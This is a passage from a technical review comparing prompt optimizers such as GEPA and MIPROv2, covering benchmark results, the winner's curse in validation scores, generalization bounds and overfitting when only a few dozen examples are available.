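GEPA catches up when the budget is larger. On GPT-OSS-20B, its average rose from 60.0 at 300 calls to 64.3 at 350, which was enough for the first pass to fit. MIPROv2 averaged 63.8 at 350 calls. At 500 calls the two were nearly level, with GEPA at 65.1 and MIPROv2 at 64.9. On Gemma, GEPA reached 71.9 at 1,000 calls, slightly above BudgetAPO's 71.6.

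The legal department's smaller selection set of 100 clauses could make this problem less severe. Out of 250 rollouts, GEPA would use 100 to score the seed. The other 150 would cover one accepted rewrite and seven rejected ones, so the search would still be very limited.

In these experiments, average scores also varied much less between runs than scores on individual benchmarks. With Gemma, the standard deviation of the seven-benchmark average was 0.5 points for MIPROv2 and 1.4 for GEPA. On HotpotQA alone, it was about 4 points for both, and 13 for another optimizer, aPSF.

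### The task can matter more than the optimizer

*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* compared GEPA with SkillOpt, another reflective optimizer that edits a document of advice accompanying the prompt. The research team had developed neither method. The comparison used two task models and included a prompt that a person wrote following ordinary good practice. HotpotQA scores are token F1 on 500 test questions, and MATH-500 scores are exact match on 250 competition problems.

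| Benchmark | Task model | One-line seed | GEPA | SkillOpt | Hand-written prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 81.5 | 80.9 | 75.3 | 79.4 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen3.8-27B | 82.2 | 82.2 | 78.9 | 79.7 |
| MATH-500 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 85.2 | 90.8 | 85.6 | 87.2 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3.8-27B | 82.8 | 90.4 | 86.4 | 86.8 |

GEPA gained 5.6 and 7.6 points on MATH-500 but nothing on HotpotQA, where it had gained 20 points or more in its developers' benchmark. These newer models already gave short, accurate answers with a one-line prompt, and the hand-written prompt lowered their scores too. In a pilot with a carefully written HotpotQA seed prompt, GEPA ran for almost ten hours and returned the seed unchanged, and SkillOpt rejected all 20 of its own proposed edits.

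With DeepSeek, the MATH-500 gain also came from getting answers finished and in the right format. Under GEPA's prompt, 18 answers changed from wrong to right and 4 from right to wrong. In 12 of the 18, the model had previously run out of tokens before giving a readable final answer, and in the other 6 it had given an equivalent answer in a format that the scorer rejected. The team found no case in which the prompt corrected faulty mathematics. These fixes are still useful, but a buyer can infer little from them about how the optimizer would handle a task that needs better judgment.

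Repeating the whole Qwen experiment changed the winner. In the earlier run, SkillOpt scored 86.4 on MATH-500 and GEPA scored 85.2. In the later run, shown in the table, GEPA led by 4 points. Three of the four optimized texts differed between the runs, and the earlier run had many server failures, which counted as wrong answers. The team couldn't separate the effects of these two differences.

In *What Does a Harness Repair?*, Xu and Chen (2026) preregistered their hypotheses and analysis before seeing the test results, and they were not promoting an optimizer. In one of their studies, they ran GEPA twice on each combination of four benchmarks and two small task models, for 16 runs in all. Each run started from an empty prompt and had a generous budget of 6,000 metric calls. The table compares test accuracy with that of a program that always answers with the most common label in the search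 data.

| Benchmark | Task model | Fixed answer | Seed prompt | GEPA, first search | GEPA, second search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial PhraseBank | SmolLM3-3B | 58.0 | 61.5 | 75.7 | 73.9 |
| Financial PhraseBank | Qwen3-1.7B | 58.0 | 63.5 | 77.8 | 75.4 |
| BoolQ | SmolLM3-3B | 61.6 | 84.1 | 83.8 | 84.1 (seed) |
| BoolQ | Qwen3-1.7B | 61.6 | 79.3 | 79.9 | 78.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | SmolLM3-3B | 11.4 | 35.3 | 35.3 (seed) | 35.3 (seed) |
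| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-1.7B | 11.4 | 39.2 | 39.9 | 39.2 (seed) |
| Autocast | SmolLM3-3B | 71.6 | 53.2 | 72.1 | 72.4 |
| Autocast | Qwen3-1.7B | 71.6 | 64.9 | 71.8 | 72.2 |

The seed prompt had the highest validation score in 4 of the 16 runs. Each of those 4 searches had collected at least 31 candidates, so budget was not the problem. GEPA improved sentiment classification of financial news (Financial PhraseBank) by 12 to 14 points. That gain is far too large to be variation between runs, since the two searches in each row ended within 2.4 points of each other.

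SmolLM3-3B gained even more on Autocast, a set of yes-or-no forecasting questions, improving by about 19 points. This gain was much less useful, because the optimized prompts led the models to answer "no" to at least 93% of the test questions, and always answering "no" would have scored about as well. Xu and Chen treat the Autocast results as exploratory because the test set fell just short of their minimum size.

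A seed can also be too poor for GEPA to repair. In an earlier study in the same paper, the seed configuration cut Qwen3-14B off after 64 tokens, before it could answer. GEPA made 975 proposals in each of two searches and accepted none, because a rewrite must score higher than its parent and they all scored zero. GEPA could change only the text of the prompt, not the token limit that caused the failure.

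In other comparisons, the ranking of methods also depended on the task and the model. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) ran APE, GEPA and the evolutionary optimizer EvoPrompt on detecting toxic comments and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The methods ranked differently on the two benchmarks. GEPA returned its seed prompt in 8 of 9 runs on toxic comments and 5 of 9 on sentence pairs. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, COPRO had a higher average than MIPROv2 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 but a lower one with each of the four other task models.

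Prompts can transfer better than the rankings do. Agrawal and colleagues took the prompts that GEPA had tuned for Qwen3 8B and ran them on GPT-4.1 Mini. The prompts raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9.00 points, more than MIPROv2 gained by searching with that model directly.

### Feedback and the model that reads it

Coordinate ascent and Bayesian search need only a score, so better feedback text mainly helps reflective methods. *AdaGEPA* changed how GEPA chooses the feedback sent to the reflection model. In tracking what a customer has asked for during a conversation, the modified version scored 7.69 points higher than default GEPA on new dialogues from familiar services, with half the rollouts. The paper was testing its own modification, but the result suggests that the choice of feedback can matter as much as the choice of optimizer.

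More feedback can make an optimizer perform worse. BudgetAPO's proposer normally reads three failing examples. When a count of failures by type replaced one of them, scores fell by an average of 8.8 points over three benchmarks. Most of that drop came from HotpotQA, where the scorer didn't distinguish types of failure and the proposer received only a total. On IFBench, scores fell by 5.1 points even when the proposer received the count and all three examples.

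The proposer's ability also matters. Liu and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 as proposer with the weaker Qwen2.5-32B and ran each method once more. GEPA's average fell by 7.4 points, COPRO's by 5.0 and MIPROv2's by 4.0. GEPA stayed well ahead on average, but on HoVer it no longer improved on the seed.

### Who proposed the winner

GEPA, ESPO, BudgetAPO, AdaGEPA and SEPO each had the best average in the paper that introduced it. So did PrefPO, which learns from pairwise preferences (*PrefPO*, 2026). This can happen without dishonesty, because developers know how to configure their own method, usually run competing methods with standard settings, and choose benchmarks that suit the problem they set out to solve. A limit of 250 calls, for instance, is realistic, but it is also the limit BudgetAPO was built for.

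Comparisons between two methods that both belong to someone else are less exposed to this bias. For GEPA and MIPROv2 there are several, and they are split:

- Liu and colleagues found GEPA ahead from both weak and strong seeds, subject to the doubts about the step-by-step tasks.
- *SecureForge* (2026) used both optimizers to reduce security flaws in AI-written code, and GEPA was significantly more effective.
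- In the BudgetAPO experiments, MIPROv2 was ahead at 250 calls and GEPA slightly ahead from 350.
- In *PrefPO*, MIPROv2 had the best score among the optimizers on three of nine tasks and GEPA on two, even though GEPA ran at its "heavy" setting with GPT-5 as the reflection model.

### What each family suits

GEPA has the best record when the seed prompt has a fault that feedback can explain and the budget covers many passes through the selection set. Its largest gains came with bad seed prompts, unstated format rules and a classification task with its own conventions. The legal department's program fits this description if the lawyer writes a short explanation with each label. GEPA loses much of its advantage when the metric returns only a number or the reflection model is weak.

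MIPROv2 is a reasonable choice when examples convey the task better than rules do. The 20 points that demonstrations added on HotpotQA support this. The 250-call experiments also support using it when the budget is too small for GEPA to get beyond its first pass. MIPROv2 needs a seed prompt that succeeds often enough to supply demonstrations. It often returned a prompt worse than the seed in the 250-call experiments, so its result also needs to be compared directly with the seed on unseen examples.

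The evidence for coordinate ascent is narrow. In one paper, COPRO came close to GEPA on three tasks where a single module answers directly, and it needs neither feedback text nor demonstrations. For programs with several modules, the only direct test is a 2024 trial by MIPRO's developers, who dropped their coordinate-ascent method because it was slower and no better.

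## Why the best validation score overstates the chosen prompt

GEPA and MIPROv2 both return the candidate prompt with the highest validation score. That score is usually higher than the prompt's accuracy on new examples, even if the metric is perfect and the prompt contains nothing copied from the validation set. Choosing the highest of several noisy scores is enough to cause this effect, which statisticians call the winner's curse.

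### The highest of ten scores

Suppose the optimizer has written ten equally good prompts, each of which labels 70% of new clauses correctly. On a validation set of $n$ clauses, one prompt's score has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.70 \times 0.30 / n}$, or about 0.092 for 25 clauses. Some prompts will score above 0.70 and others below, depending on which clauses happen to be in the set. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the winner's expected score is

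$$0.70 + 1.54 \times 0.092 \approx 0.84$$

If the seed prompt is also 70% accurate, the department would on average see a gain of 14 points, even though the chosen prompt is no more accurate than the seed. With 200 clauses, the standard error is 0.032, and the winner's expected score is about 0.75.

The multiplier grows slowly with the number of candidates, from 1.54 for 10 candidates to 2.51 for 100. Some papers approximate the multiplier for $K$ candidates by $\sqrt{2 \ln K}$, which is too high for short searches (for 10 candidates, it gives 2.15 instead of 1.54).

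Real candidates differ in quality, so the winner is usually better than average as well as lucky. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the candidates' true accuracies and $e$ the standard error of each score. In the model that Hu and Tang use, the real share of the winner's lead over the average candidate is

$$h^2 = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2}$$

For ten candidates with an average accuracy of 0.70 and $s = 0.05$, this gives:

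| | 25 clauses | 200 clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Real share of the winner's lead | 23% | 70% |
| Winner's expected validation score | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Winner's expected true accuracy | 0.74 | 0.76 |

The winner is worth using in both cases, but with 25 clauses its validation score is 12 points too high. Hu and Tang checked this formula against the held-out scores from their rewriting loops. With 16 selection examples, only 1% to 51% of the winner's measured lead was real, depending on the task and model.

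### Errors that the candidates share

These calculations treat the errors in the candidates' scores as independent. But all the candidates answer the same clauses, and rewrites of one instruction tend to fail on the same ones. An easy set of clauses raises every score together, which doesn't help one candidate overtake another. Only the part of the error specific to each candidate contributes to the winner's curse.

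If the errors have correlation $\rho$, the excess is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With $\rho = 0.75$, the 14 points in the first example become 7. The shared error remains, but it is as likely to lower the scores as to raise them, and much of it cancels when the department subtracts the seed's score on the same clauses. In Hu and Tang's runs, the candidate-specific part made up 44% to 60% of the variance of the error in measured gains, which would reduce the excess by about a quarter to a third. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found a similar effect among image classifiers, whose similarity allowed a test set to be reused more times before overfitting.

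Similar candidates are also hard to rank. In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*, the median rank correlation between candidates' scores during the search and their held-out scores was only 0.20. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) describes two prompts that each got 16 of 24 development examples right but differed by 10 examples on a held-out set of 120.

The winner's curse can also make an optimizer appear to have overlooked a better prompt. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* examined 152 candidates from searches on toxic comments. The candidates with the best test scores beat the returned prompts by an average of 0.021. Choosing the best candidate on one half of the test data and scoring it on the other half reduced the advantage to −0.001.

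### A bound for a fixed list of prompts

The figures so far are averages. Hoeffding's inequality gives a limit that holds with high probability. For one prompt chosen in advance and a metric between 0 and 1, the probability that the validation score exceeds the true mean by more than $t$ is at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. For $K$ prompts, the probability that this happens to at least one is at most $K e^{-2nt^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $t$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every prompt on the list satisfies

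$$\text{gap} \leq \sqrt{\frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The bound covers every prompt on the list, so it covers the winner. For 30 prompts and $\delta = 0.05$, it is 0.36 with 25 clauses, 0.18 with 100 and 0.08 with 500. A prompt that scored 0.90 on 25 clauses could therefore have a true accuracy as low as 0.54. The bound is pessimistic because it gets no tighter when the candidates share their errors. It also assumes that the clauses are drawn independently, so 100 clauses from a single contract provide much less evidence than 100 from different contracts.

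### When scores shape later candidates

The bound requires a list that does not depend on the validation set. MIPROv2 can meet this condition if it writes its whole pool of instructions and demonstrations from the training clauses. Validation scores then influence which combinations it tries, but every combination still comes from that pool. $K$ must therefore count all the combinations it could have tried, which is 10,000 in the earlier contract example. With 100 validation clauses, this raises the bound from 0.18 to 0.25.

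GEPA has no such pool. Validation scores determine which candidate it rewrites next, so they influence the text of every later prompt.

An extreme example shows how this can push the gap above the bound. Suppose the labels of a yes-or-no task are coin flips, so no prompt can exceed 50% on new examples. An optimizer writes 101 arbitrary rules and scores each on 100 validation examples. It reverses every rule that scored below 50%, then writes one last prompt that takes a majority vote of all 101 rules. Each rule now agrees with the validation labels slightly more often than not, and the vote combines these small advantages. The last prompt scores about 79% on the validation set, a gap of 0.29, although the bound for 102 fixed prompts is 0.20. The optimizer used only the scores, not the validation examples themselves. Counting every vote it could have produced would make $K$ about $2^{101}$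 and the bound 0.60, which is too large to be useful.

Real optimizers exploit the scores much less efficiently, but reuse still has a measurable effect. Hu and Tang's loops ran for 20 generations and used the same selection examples throughout. The table shows how far the current instruction's selection score exceeded its held-out accuracy, in points, minus the same difference for the seed.

| Selection examples | Generations 1–3 | Generations 4–10 | Generations 11–20 |
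|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.6 | 11.8 | 13.6 |
| 64 | 3.6 | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| 256 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

The excess grows more slowly in later generations. This may be because an instruction with a lucky score is hard to beat, so the loop accepts fewer replacements. Hu and Tang call this lock-in, though their experiments don't isolate it as the cause.

They also tested GEPA, with 16 validation examples and 1,000 metric calls. Its validation scores implied a gain of 38.8 points on classifying questions, but the real gain was 19.2. On classifying bank customers' messages, the implied gain was 18.8 points and the real gain was 1.2. With 256 validation examples, implied and real gains differed by at most 3 points. Where GEPA's overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times what the best-of-$K$ model predicted. For MIPROv2 with 16 examples, the model predicted an overstatement of 9.0 points on the question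 task, but the actual overstatement was 5.5. This pattern would make sense if reusing the validation examples adds to the luck of the final choice, but it rests on few comparisons.

Using more validation examples makes the score more accurate but does not always produce a better prompt. After 2,250 calls, GEPA's real gain on the question task was 18.5 points with 16 validation examples and 19.0 with 256. Each full evaluation took fewer calls with the smaller set, so GEPA could try many more rewrites. MIPROv2, which tried the same number of combinations in both cases, gained 5.8 points with 16 examples and 11.4 with 256.

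### A bound for every possible prompt

A bound can allow for reuse if it covers every prompt that the search could have written. The derivation above gives each of the $K$ prompts an equal share, $1/K$, of the allowed failure probability. The shares can be unequal. If each possible prompt $p$ has a weight $P(p)$, fixed without looking at the scored examples, and the weights sum to at most 1, the same argument gives

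$$\text{gap} \leq \sqrt{\frac{-\ln P(p) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

This holds for all prompts at once, no matter how the optimizer found the winner. PAC-Bayes theory, in which the weights are called a prior, generalizes it from single prompts to probability distributions over prompts. A useful prior gives high weight to the kind of prompt the search is likely to return.

In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) use a language model's probabilities as the prior. $P(p)$ is the probability that the model would write prompt $p$ after reading some introductory text. For the prompt "Does this input contain hate speech?", $-\ln P$ was 39.6 with no introduction and 26.9 with an "informative" introduction that mentioned hate speech detection. The optimizer can also tune the introduction on part of the data, but those examples no longer count toward $n$.

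Madras and colleagues tested this with Gemini 2.0 Flash on online comments labeled for hate speech. In most runs, the optimizer minimized the bound on the error rate instead of the training error. The bounds have 90% confidence, and the last column gives each bound recalculated as if the optimizer had scored the prompt on 160 examples.

| Prompt | Introduction | $-\ln P$ | Training error | Test error | Bound | Bound at 160 |
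|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is this hate speech?" | Informative | 17.4 | 0.131 | 0.112 | 0.468 | 0.468 |
| "Does this statement contain hate speech? (Yes/No)" | Tuned on data | 28.9 | 0.133 | 0.104 | 0.695 | 0.587 |
| "Is this message hateful or discriminatory?" | None | 44.5 | 0.133 | 0.149 | 0.882 | 0.734 |
| Long definition, optimized for accuracy | Informative | 83.3 | 0.087 | 0.141 | 1.63 | 0.953 |

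The best bound guarantees an error rate below 47%, when the measured rate was 11%. That is too loose to base a deployment decision on, but it is still informative, unlike a bound of 1.63, because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The long prompt had the lowest training error but a higher test error than either of the first two prompts. The confidence intervals of all the test errors overlap, so this is only weak evidence that favoring short, natural prompts reduces overfitting.

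The figures in the last column match the inequality printed in the paper only if you halve its final term. The printed version gives 0.61 for the best prompt. The simpler formula above gives 0.38 for the same prompt, so a bound below one half is justified whichever version of the inequality is correct.

These bounds are of little use for the prompts that GEPA writes. If a model gave each token of a 500-token prompt a probability of one half, $-\ln P$ would be 347. With 100 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound on the gap would be 1.3.

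### Overtuning in hyperparameter search

Engineers face the same problem when they tune hyperparameters, the settings of a learning algorithm. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) distinguishes a misleading score from a bad choice. To apply this distinction to prompts, suppose the seed prompt's test accuracy is 70%. The search first prefers prompt A, which scores 80% on validation and 78% on the test, then replaces it with prompt B, which scores 84% on validation and 75% on the test. B's generalization gap, its validation accuracy minus its test accuracy, is 9 points. The overtuning is 3 points, the test accuracy lost by moving from A to B. Relative overtuning is this loss divided by the largest gain in test accuracy over the seed that the search had achieved, here 3/8 or about 38%. If B had scored 79% on the test, its gap would be 5 points but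 there would be no overtuning.

Schneider and colleagues reanalyzed data from seven large studies. In 38.5% of runs, tuning hardly improved test performance. Of the remaining runs, about 60% had no overtuning. In about 10%, relative overtuning exceeded 100%, which means the search ended with a worse setting than the one it started from.

Overtuning was less common with more data and with repeated cross-validation, which averages the score over many splits. Longer searches made it more likely, though the effect leveled off. The benefit of cross-validation only partly carries over to prompts. A fixed prompt doesn't need retraining on each split, so the equivalent is to score it on more examples. Schneider and colleagues also cite a study of Kaggle competitions that found little overfitting to public test sets despite heavy reuse.

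### How large the bias is in prompt searches

*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* estimated how much of an apparent gain luck alone could produce. Its simulation took the score differences between the selected candidate and the seed on each example and subtracted their average. It then randomly flipped the signs of the results to simulate as many candidates as the optimizer had tried, and kept the best one. The table gives the results, in points, for four runs with DeepSeek V4 Flash.

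| Run | Examples | Candidates | Validation gain | Median gain from luck | 95th percentile from luck | Test gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 100 | 9 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 4.6 | −0.8 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 100 | 20 | 0.8 | 5.9 | 9.1 | −6.2 |
| SkillOpt, MATH-500 | 50 | 20 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 9.8 | 0.4 |
| GEPA, MATH-500 | 100 | 3 | 6.0 | 1.9 | 4.9 | 4.4 |

SkillOpt and GEPA both gained 6.0 points on validation. SkillOpt's gain is about what the best of 20 candidates would show by luck on 50 examples if none of them were a real improvement. GEPA's gain is larger than luck would usually produce with three candidates on 100 examples, and it was the only gain that largely carried over to the test set. The simulation behind these estimates treats successive candidates as independent, which exaggerates the role of luck.

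Even a large gain in selection score can fail to carry over to the test set. With Qwen3.8-27B on HotpotQA, SkillOpt's selection score rose from 62.0 to 77.6, but its test score was 3.2 points below the baseline.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, tuned prompts for eleven models on mathematics and law questions. When they scored the winning prompt on the same examples used to choose it, the results were 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value. This gap probably exaggerates the bias, because the reference gives nearly equal weight to every shortlisted prompt, and a real winner should beat the average. When they instead repeatedly chose the winner on one part of the data and scored it on the rest, the results were 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than when they reused the same examples. That difference is a more plausible estimate of the bias.

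### Changes on individual test examples

*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* compared validation and test gains for 17 edited prompts. GPT-5 rewrote prompts for two smaller models in at most three rounds, with 14 to 32 examples assigned to each validation set. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on validation and 5.2 points on test. The test gain was 66% of the validation gain, although the paper's introduction and conclusion give 61%.

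Selection bias may explain little of this difference. Eight of the 17 runs returned the prompt from the last round, regardless of its validation score, and their average gain fell from 7.8 points on validation to 3.4 on the test. The other nine returned the prompt with the best validation score, and their average gain fell only from 8.0 to 6.7. The groups are small and cover different tasks, but selection bias alone would have produced a larger drop in the nine runs. From the second round on, GPT-5 read the validation examples whose results had changed, so it could fit its rules to them directly. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, by contrast, attributes its own smaller test gain to selection on a small sample with a noisy judge.

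The average also doesn't show how many individual answers changed. Across all the test sets, the models newly solved 101 examples and newly failed 59, for a net gain of 42. On a task about hearsay evidence, GPT-4.1 Mini's validation accuracy rose from 76% to 96%, but on the 49 test examples it newly solved seven and newly failed six.

Some of these changes come from variability in the model's output. In the study, rerunning an unchanged prompt on 42 instruction-following examples changed one result, while running an edited prompt on the same examples changed ten.

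A separate experiment on the hearsay task tested the effect of showing the optimizer the examples used for the final score. When the 64 test examples were kept hidden, accuracy on them rose from 68.8% to 73.4%. When the optimizer received them as feedback, accuracy rose to 95.3%.

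## Optimizing with a few dozen examples

In July 2026, Prateek Singh reported in *MAGE* that GEPA had cut a model's accuracy almost in half on GSM8K-Hard, a set of arithmetic word problems that take three or four steps each. With 30 training examples, GEPA's prompts averaged 34.0% on the test, compared with 62.4% for the seed prompt. The winner's curse makes a prompt look better than it is, but it does not usually leave the prompt 28 points below the seed. Singh attributes the drop to overfitting, though the paper's own results give reasons to doubt this.

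### What happened in MAGE

Singh used GPT-4o mini and fixed the split in advance, with 30 problems for training and 50 for the test. Each search ran for three rounds with three candidate prompts per round. GEPA's test score had a standard deviation of 7.0 points over five repetitions, so its drop below the seed prompt's score is too large to be variation between runs. Singh's own optimizer, which adds a memory and other components to GEPA, also did worse than the seed, at 46.4%. A hand-written prompt for arithmetic scored 70.0% without optimization.

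Singh's explanation is that each example has a lot of influence when there are only 30. If several failures are alike, they dominate what the reflection model reads, and the prompt drifts toward a strategy that suits only those problems.

A prompt that has overfitted should do well on the training examples. The paper reports training scores for one repetition, and GEPA's rose only from 10 problems out of 30 (33.3%) with the seed prompt to 12 (40.0%). If the seed prompt was really 62.4% accurate, it should have solved about 19 and beaten every rewrite.

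The seed prompt therefore seems to have scored 33% on one set of problems and 62% on the other. A random split of similar problems would rarely produce such a large gap. Perhaps the training problems were harder, or the two scores were measured under different conditions, such as different ways of extracting the answer. Elsewhere, the paper gives the seed's accuracy as about 33%. If that is the right baseline for GEPA's 34.0%, the search raised accuracy by only about one percentage point. But the training scores are also questionable, because the same table includes a score of 41.7%, which the paper acknowledges is impossible with 30 problems.

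Output format is another possible cause. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, GEPA's best prompt for competition mathematics told the model to output only the final boxed answer. This worked well because the models in that study reason before they write their visible answer. GPT-4o mini has no separate reasoning stage, so a similar rule would stop it from working through the problem. A loss of this size is plausible, given how much telling PaLM 2-L to think step by step improved its accuracy on GSM8K.

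The starting program was also weak. Singh ran the reflective optimizers on a plain instruction, without the step-by-step format that DSPy can add automatically, so a rewrite could lose whatever wording had led the model to show its working. Singh also wrote a new implementation of GEPA instead of using the published code. Singh reports that the baseline and training scores match the original, but Agrawal and colleagues did not include GSM8K-Hard in their six benchmarks.

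Other experiments in *MAGE* suggest that a small training set alone did not cause the collapse. With 30 logical deduction examples, GEPA averaged 79.2%, the same as OPRO, which returned the seed prompt unchanged. With Llama 3.1 8B and only 12 arithmetic training problems, GEPA scored 71.1%, compared with about 70% for the seed prompt. Despite these doubts, the results still support the modest conclusion that a good hand-written prompt can beat an optimized one when examples are scarce, so it belongs in the comparison.

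### A clearer case with six examples

*BayesPO* (2026) tuned prompts on six examples per task. Its optimizer minimizes the training energy, which measures how badly a prompt fits those examples. The table compares its prompts with those from APE.

| Task | Training energy, APE | Training energy, BayesPO | Test accuracy, APE | Test accuracy, BayesPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second letter of a word | 178 | 91 | 10% | 63% |
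| Word in context | 236 | 129 | 8% | 34% |
| Membership | 324 | 147 | 81% | 49% |
| Starting with | 191 | 141 | 33% | 14% |
| Difference | 86 | 72 | 100% | 100% |

The fit to the six examples improved on every task, but test accuracy fell on two tasks. On the membership task, the new prompt added an overly specific rule about length. According to the paper, the rule suited the six examples but failed on most others. This is a better example of overfitting than the one in *MAGE*, because the training objective improved while the test score got worse.

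Six examples were still enough to raise accuracy by 53 points on the second-letter task. The APE prompt had shifted toward specifying the second-to-last letter, and a few examples can expose a mistake like that.

### How prompts collect narrow rules

The length rule is typical of overfitting in text. A proposer model reads a few failures and adds a rule for them, then does the same for the next batch. The prompt gets longer, and each new rule may apply to fewer inputs.

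Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, define a measure of this problem. Each rule $r$ in a prompt has a scope $s(r)$ between 0 and 1, which is its average relevance over the inputs the prompt should handle. If $\bar{s}(p)$ is the average scope of all the rules in prompt $p$, the prompt's inefficiency is its length in tokens times its narrowness:

$$\mathcal{I}(p) = |p|_{\text{tok}} \times \left(1 - \bar{s}(p)\right)$$

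In their example of a task that involves counting objects, a rule to list every item before counting has a wide scope, while the rule "When the input mentions tomatoes, count them as vegetables, not fruits" has a narrow one. Suppose a 40-token prompt contains only the listing rule, with a scope of 0.95. Its inefficiency is $40 \times 0.05 = 2$. An optimizer then adds nine rules like the one about tomatoes, each 20 tokens long and relevant to 2% of inputs. The prompt now has 220 tokens and an average scope of 0.113, so its inefficiency is $220 \times 0.887 \approx 195$.

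Fu and colleagues use the formula as a guide and never calculate it during a search, because nobody can measure scope directly. Their optimizer, TextReg, works on the two factors in three stages:

1. A language model sorts each proposed correction into general rules, patches for particular cases and changes of style. TextReg keeps only the general rules. It also stores the rules it has accepted and counts how often each recurs, since a correction that keeps coming up is more likely to be general.
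2. After each rewrite, TextReg compares the new prompt with the previous one. If the prompt has grown by more than 20%, it writes a request to shorten it. If a language model judges that the rules have become narrower, it writes a request to generalize them.
3. The next rewrite receives both the task corrections and these requests. The corrections take priority, so TextReg can still add a long or specialized rule if the task needs it.

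The sorting in the first stage is hardest when examples are scarce. Each TextReg run uses 36 training examples. If the legal department has a convention that affects 3% of clauses, it will appear in about one of the 36, and a genuine rule based on that one example will look just like a patch for an odd case.

### TextReg on harder versions of the task

Fu and colleagues tuned prompts on puzzles with three objects and tested them on puzzles with five or seven. In logical deduction, the model works out the order of objects from clues, and in the tracking task, it follows a series of swaps. The proposer was GPT-4o, and each method ran four times. The table gives average accuracy over four small open models. The fixed prompt is just a request for step-by-step reasoning.

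| Test | Fixed prompt | TextGrad | TextGrad with as many calls as TextReg | TextReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction, 5 objects | 55.2 | 49.8 | 54.9 | 56.9 |
| Logical deduction, 7 objects | 49.3 | 46.1 | 50.1 | 51.5 |
| Tracking, 5 objects | 56.5 | 59.4 | 63.0 | 68.4 |
| Tracking, 7 objects | 52.0 | 57.7 | 63.6 | 64.1 |

TextReg's largest gain over TextGrad was 11.8 points, on five-object deduction with Phi-3.5-Mini, where TextReg scored 57.9% and TextGrad scored 46.1%. But the fixed prompt scored 57.0%, so most of that gap came from TextGrad making the prompt worse. On the tracking task, TextReg improved on the fixed prompt by about 12 points on average.

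TextReg also makes about twice as many calls to the proposer as TextGrad. Fu and colleagues tested a version of TextGrad that samples eight rewrites per step and picks one, which takes slightly more calls than TextReg. TextReg's average lead on these four tests was 2.3 points over this version, compared with 7.0 over ordinary TextGrad. Sampling more rewrites per step can therefore provide much of TextReg's advantage without any control of length or scope.

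The prompts grew, as the theory predicts. In one set of runs, TextGrad's prompts went from 41 tokens to 351 over 12 steps, while accuracy on seven-object puzzles fell from 42.0% to 39.8%. TextReg's prompts reached 160 tokens and 47.0% accuracy. Length explains only part of this difference, because a third optimizer, REVOLVE, produced shorter prompts than TextReg (131 tokens) but scored lower (43.9%). TextGrad with a simple length penalty also did worse than TextReg on all four tests.

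TextGrad's prompts did better than the seed on new three-object puzzles, so they were not overfitted in the usual sense. They scored 92.2% for deduction and 89.8% for tracking, up from 91.0% and 84.5%. TextReg scored 91.5% and 86.0%, giving up some accuracy on the original task for better results on harder ones. Fu and colleagues therefore call the problem "distributional overfitting". A test set of similar puzzles would not have revealed it. The legal department would face the same problem if it tuned a prompt on short purchase agreements and then used it on long outsourcing contracts.

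Data were also less scarce than the 36 examples suggest. For the puzzles, the optimizers had another 100 validation examples for deciding which rewrites to accept.

### Instructions or demonstrations

If narrow rules are the problem, demonstrations might be safer, since they contain no rules. Wan, Sun and colleagues found evidence for this in *Teach Better or Show Smarter?* (2024), which compared four instruction optimizers with several ways of choosing demonstrations on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. They used 20% of each task's examples, about 50 at most, for validation and the rest for testing.

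With PaLM 2 as the task model, the seed instruction "Let's think step by step." averaged 60.3%. The best instruction optimizer, ProTeGi, raised this to 68.1%. Keeping the seed instruction and searching for three good demonstrations raised it to 72.9%, and optimizing both the instruction and the demonstrations raised it to 77.3%. Demonstrations had a smaller generalization gap than instructions in every combination of model and task tested. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with much smaller validation sets, optimized instructions matched or beat demonstrations in validation, but the gain did not carry over to the test set.

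Wan and colleagues also found that some instructions worked because they contained examples. ProTeGi's best instruction for putting adjectives in the right order included several validation questions, apparently copied from its notes on the model's errors. The full prompt scored 84.5%, the copied examples alone 80.5%, and the instruction without them 71.0%.

Agrawal and colleagues repeated the generalization-gap comparison in 2025 and got the opposite result. GEPA's instructions had a smaller gap than MIPROv2's prompts, which combine instructions and demonstrations. The researchers suggest that newer models are better at following instructions and at reflecting on their own errors.

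The difference could also come from how the two studies divided their data. Wan and colleagues used one set of examples for several purposes in their experiments. ProTeGi's proposer read the failures in the validation set, and the prompt with the best score on that same set was then selected, so a detail copied from a failure could raise the score directly. GEPA uses separate sets for proposing and selecting prompts, so a copied answer would not widen its gap.

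This explanation isn't complete either. Wan and colleagues also took their demonstrations from the validation set, which should have widened their gap too, but it stayed small. The same happened on Iris, where random search over demonstrations lost only about a point between training and test. Perhaps three demonstrations chosen from a fixed pool leave less room for overfitting than a page of free text. Varying the kind of prompt and the split separately could settle this, but neither study did so.

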